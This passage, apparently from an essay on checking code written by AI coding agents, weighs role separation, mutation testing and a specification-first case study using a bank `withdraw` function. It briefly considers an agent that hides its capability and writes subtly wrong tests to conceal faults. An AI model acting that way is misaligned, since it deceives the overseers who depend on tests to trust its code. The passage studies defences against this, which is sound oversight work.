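Each measure is meant to add more difficulty to writing subtly wrong tests than to writing correct ones, so that an agent that can only just do the task has no capacity left to hide a fault. This argument is weaker for easy tasks, and it fails if an agent conceals how capable it is. `withdraw` is an easy task, so the difficulty of the work would not stop an agent from hiding something. Separate roles would still help against an accidental loss. The agent that rewrites the error message could not loosen the tests for the guard and the log,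 so both tests would fail if it dropped those behaviours. But those tests exist only if somebody has already decided that the bank needs both behaviours.

The opposing view is that experts must still understand the code. Repeated checking removes only the errors that a test, score or reviewer can detect, and optimising for those checks may even make the errors they miss more common. The agent's documentation of its own code doesn't solve this, because it isn't independent evidence.

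People are also more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a pleasing one. In AI safety research, for example, a scoring bug could make a technique look better than it is while every automated test passes. Similarly, a bank customer who gains 50 by withdrawing −50 has little reason to complain.

This objection also applies to mutation testing, which can't detect a requirement that never reached the code. But someone could understand every line of the rewritten `withdraw` and still not know that it used to write to a log. As agents write more code, there also aren't enough experts to read it all, so the objection is strongest for code where a hidden error would do serious harm.

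A third approach moves the checking to a written specification. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, used it for a change to a 717,725-line program. The program had assumed that a panel stays open while an AI request is running, and the change had to let users close the panel without ending the request. The process had five stages:

1. The agent studied the request and the existing code, and Abenhaïm confirmed the scope.
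2. The agent wrote a specification, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
3. In 14 sessions, the agent compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it about 85 times. The number of affected files grew from 110 to 160 as it found more dependencies.
4. The agent wrote the code, and nobody reviewed it.
5. In 17 sessions, the agent compared the code with the now frozen specification and made 116 corrections. It stopped after two sessions in a row without a finding.

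The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. The program worked on its first run, its older tests showed no regression, and Abenhaïm saw no bug in about thirty further sessions.

This is one case with no comparison, and its author's company makes the agent. Abenhaïm doesn't report how many hours the operator spent. Meeting the stopping rule is weak evidence of correctness, because the number of corrections didn't fall steadily. Three sessions in a row had four corrections each, the next had ten, and the last two had none.

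The third stage would be the most valuable for `withdraw`. An agent that compares the planned change with the existing function could find the guard and the log entry and write both into the specification before anyone rewrites the code. If it missed the log entry, every later session would check the code against a specification that doesn't mention one, and all of them could finish without finding a problem. A person who only skimmed Abenhaïm's 55-page specification might not notice either. Mutants of the parent version could help, because the agent could check whether the specification rules out each survivor. Checking M6 would then lead the agent to ask about the log while the omission could still be fixed by adding one sentence to the specification.
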